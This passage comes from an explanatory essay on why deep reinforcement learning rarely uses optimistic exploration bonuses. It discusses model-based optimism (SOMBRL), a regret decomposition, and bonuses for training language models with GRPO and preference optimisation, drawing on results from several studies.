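The study counts against Premise 5, because these bonuses do get passed back and still gave no general advantage. It is not conclusive, since novelty is only a rough measure of uncertainty about value, and a more accurate one might have done better.

### Optimism with a learned model

The strongest recent case for optimism in deep reinforcement learning comes from learners that build a model of their environment. An optimistic learner of this kind would normally choose a policy and a model jointly, taking the pair with the highest predicted return among all models that fit the data. This optimisation is hard. The most efficient earlier solution, H-UCRL, gives the policy one extra imaginary control for each dimension of the state, which it uses to pick the most favourable prediction for that dimension. A simulated humanoid with 21 real controls and a 67-dimensional state therefore has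 88 controls in total.

SOMBRL, the method of Sukhija and colleagues, avoids this search. It works in two steps, which it repeats after each episode:

1. It fits several models to the data. Their average prediction serves as the model, and their disagreement, σ, measures parametric uncertainty.
2. It trains a policy inside the average model to maximise the sum of r + λσ over the episode, where λ sets the amount of exploration.

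This counts as optimism because the sum is an upper bound on the true return if λ is large enough. A policy's return in the average model can differ from its true return only if the model is wrong somewhere along the path, and the total σ along the path limits how wrong it can be. Sukhija and colleagues prove that regret then grows more slowly than the number of episodes for many kinds of smooth dynamics. The proof uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models whose uncertainty has an exact formula. With neural networks, Sukhija and colleagues adjust λ automatically during training, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

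Learning a model also avoids most of the difficulty in premises 2 to 4. The label for each state and action is the observed next state, which contains no learned value and doesn't depend on the later policy. Estimating σ is therefore ordinary supervised learning, as in a bandit. Training the policy inside the model then carries the uncertainty back to earlier states.

Sukhija and colleagues added the bonus to three existing algorithms and measured median performance over five runs. With MBPO, which combines a learned model with SAC, the optimistic version did best on every task in the main comparison. It solved MountainCar and CartPole with sparse rewards, while the versions without a bonus failed. With Dreamer, the bonus made little difference on most tasks but helped on two, *Venture* and spinning an object with a robotic finger. Without the bonus, Dreamer scored nothing on *Venture*. In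 Taïga and colleagues' study, Rainbow with ε-greedy had only 25 points on that game after 10 million frames but later reached about 1,600. Whether a game needs a bonus can therefore depend on the learner and on how long it trains.

The bonus mattered more when exploring lowered the reward. When Sukhija and colleagues subtracted a penalty for large actions from the reward in CartPole and the finger task, Dreamer failed on both, while the optimistic version got much higher returns.

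They also trained a radio-controlled car to drift into a parking position. In simulation, the learners with and without the bonus did about equally well when the reward guided the car at every step, but the gap between them grew as the reward became sparser. On the real car, with a sparse reward, the learner with the bonus mastered the manoeuvre within 20 attempts. The learner without it succeeded in only one of five training runs, and in the other four it learned to stay still.

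### Other reasons for the sparse use

The car experiment supports the idea that many tasks don't need optimism, which is a simple alternative to Premise 5. With the same task, car and learning algorithm, the bonus began to help only as the reward became sparser. Engineers can often design a reward that guides a robot toward the behavior they want, which may be easier than improving its exploration. The same explanation fits the Atari results and Moerland and colleagues' own tests, where ε-greedy did reasonably well on the standard Gym tasks.

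Bonuses also take work to tune. For ICM, Taïga and colleagues list six values of one setting and nine of another. If they tried every combination with five runs of 200 million frames each, they used 54 billion frames of *Montezuma's Revenge* before the main experiment. For ε-greedy, they kept Rainbow's existing schedule, which needed no tuning.

Sukhija and colleagues write that simple exploration remains dominant because optimistic algorithms with guarantees require too much computation in practice. In their small-scale tests, H-UCRL took about three times as long to run as their own method and explored less well. But computation can't be the whole explanation, because some forms of optimism require little more of it. The uncertainty Bellman equation barely slowed DQN, and SOMBRL's main extra computation is training several models.

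Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer two reasons why deep reinforcement learning has overlooked optimism. One is again that the algorithms are intractable. The other is estimation error, which they explain by splitting the regret of an episode into two parts:

regret = (V* − Ṽ) + (Ṽ − V)

Here V* is the best possible return, V is the true return of the policy the learner chose, and Ṽ is the return the learner predicted for it. Optimism makes V* − Ṽ zero or negative, so regret is low if the prediction is also accurate. Suppose V* is 10 and one badly fitted model in an ensemble predicts a return of 20 for a policy that earns 3. An optimistic learner will follow this policy because the model overestimates its return. V* − Ṽ is then −10 and Ṽ − V is 17, so the regret is 7.

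In a table, the resulting experience would correct the mistake. In a deep network, new errors can appear elsewhere. Pacchiano and colleagues found that an optimistic learner could keep exploiting its least accurate models, which made most of its experience useless or even harmful. When they reduced this error, optimism matched the best existing methods on continuous control tasks. Like Premise 5, this explanation attributes the problem to unreliable estimates, but it applies even to a learner that passes its uncertainty back correctly.

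The timing also fits Premise 5 poorly. Bootstrapped DQN dates from 2016 and the uncertainty Bellman equation from 2018, so methods that pass uncertainty back have been available for years. If their absence had been the main reason to avoid optimism, some standard algorithms should use one by now. Designers might have avoided these methods because of other flaws, but then those flaws would be part of the explanation.

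### Language models as a test case

Training a language model with GRPO involves no bootstrapping, so it offers a way to test Premise 5. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer ends up with about 1.7 and each incorrect one with about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

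If we treat a whole answer as one action, the problem is close to a contextual bandit, with the question as the context and a fixed reward for each answer. The target contains no learned value, so the difficulties in premises 2 to 4 don't arise. If those difficulties were the main obstacle to optimism, we would expect optimism to be common here.

GRPO nevertheless explores only by sampling from the current model, which can fail badly. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a question correctly, only about 1 in 625 groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one. In the other groups, every reward is 0, so the model learns nothing from the question.

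Song and colleagues found that training can even make exploration worse. They compared the answers a model gave during GRPO training with the same number of answers from the original model. The model being trained solved more questions at first but fewer in the end. As it became more certain about questions it had solved, it also gave fewer different answers to questions it hadn't solved. This happens because one network is used for all the questions, so a bandit algorithm with a separate estimate for each question would not have the problem.

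### An optimistic bonus for preference learning

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that sampling from the current model can fail even with only two possible answers. They studied a related kind of training called direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a person or another model says which of two answers is better. As in GRPO, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If the original model almost never gives the better answer, and the penalty has a small weight β, training may never discover that answer within

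½e^(1/(8β))

rounds. For β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. The example has a single step, so bootstrapping plays no part in the failure.

Their remedy, XPO, adds only one term to the DPO objective. In each round, the algorithm collects one answer from the current model and one from the original model, and the extra term lowers the probability of the original model's answers. Because probabilities must sum to one, the trained model becomes more likely to say things that the original wouldn't have said.

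This is optimism in a less obvious form. For the ideal model, Xie and colleagues show that

β ln(new probability / original probability) = reward − V

where the probabilities are for one complete answer and V is the value of the prompt, meaning the best result achievable from it after allowing for the penalty. Making ordinary answers less likely therefore amounts to assuming that V is higher than those answers suggest. The amount of data XPO needs depends on how varied the possible policies are, and no longer grows exponentially with 1/β.

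The proof gives some support to the idea behind Premise 5, because optimism became easier to implement when part of the difficulty with bootstrapped targets disappeared. Xie and colleagues treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action in an MDP where the next state is the text so far plus the new token. They point out that these deterministic transitions remove a well-known difficulty in estimating Bellman errors, and so allow a much simpler objective than optimism usually requires in large problems.

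The measured benefit was modest. After three rounds of training a model with 8 billion parameters, XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, while DPO without the extra term scored 27.3 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift such scores by 3 or 4 points, more than either gain.

### Bonuses for correct reasoning

Song and colleagues tried a more direct adaptation of UCB1. Counting whole answers would be useless, because a model rarely writes the same text twice. But many different chains of reasoning end in the same final result, and even after a large number of samples there were fewer than 50 distinct results per question on average. The bonus for a result that the model has given N times is

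1/√N

with a maximum of 1. The model could collect this bonus by simply changing the last line of its answer, so Song and colleagues let the training signal affect only the reasoning before it.

The bonus consistently helped the model solve more of the questions it practised on during training. On new questions, it significantly improved results in only one of the main comparisons, with a Llama model trained on easy problems. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus rewards wrong results for too long. A single reward of 0 removes all uncertainty about whether a result is wrong, but the result's bonus is still 0.5 after four tries.

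Subtracting a constant from the bonus gave better results. With a constant of 0.5, the adjusted bonus is positive for results the model has given fewer than four times and negative for those it has given more than four times. With three runs per experiment, this version beat GRPO on nearly all test measures for both a Llama and a Qwen model. Another version, which penalised repeated results within the latest group of answers, also beat GRPO and kept the trained model's answers more varied.

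Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, used a bonus closer to LinUCB's. They summarise each answer by averaging the network's internal activity over its tokens, which gives a list of features h, and add a multiple of

hᵀΣ⁻¹h

to the reward. Σ plays the role of LinUCB's matrix A, but it includes only the answers in the current group. If seven of eight answers have identical features of length 1, the eighth has completely different ones, and the regularisation constant is 1, the bonus is 0.125 for each of the seven and 0.5 for the eighth.

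They measured success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did as well with 80 answers after this training as with 256 after plain GRPO. The training also avoided a known side effect of GRPO, which can leave a model less likely to find a correct answer in many attempts than it was before training.

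This bonus uses a formula from optimism, but it rewards variety within each group of answers rather than uncertainty. Because Σ resets with each group, an unusual answer gets the same bonus however often the model has given it in earlier groups, so the bonus doesn't fade as the learner becomes more certain.

### What confounds the test

GRPO is a standard algorithm that uses neither optimism nor bootstrapping, so something other than bootstrapping must explain why it doesn't use optimism. But we can't infer from this how important bootstrapping is elsewhere, because language models differ from ordinary bandits in ways that also affect optimism.

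The most obvious obstacle is the number of actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. UCB1 begins by trying every arm once, so it would never finish this first step. Any practical bonus has to generalise from answers the model has given to those it hasn't, which is difficult for neural networks even when the targets are fixed. Removing bootstrapping therefore replaces one obstacle with another that may be just as serious.

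Pretraining has the opposite effect, since it makes exploration less necessary. A DQN program starts with random weights and no information about its game. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text, and sampling from it produces mostly sensible attempts, some of which are correct. That may be why such simple exploration works so well. All the training experiments described here used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models may need bonuses less on these problems but more on harder ones.

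The goal also differs, because UCB1 keeps regret low on the arms it plays, whereas a language model is trained to answer questions it hasn't seen. Song and colleagues' first bonus comes closest to a fair test, because it counts a small number of results with fixed rewards and doesn't use bootstrapping. As optimism does in a bandit, the bonus helped the model find more of the rewards available in training, but a model that had found more correct answers in training was not reliably better at new questions.
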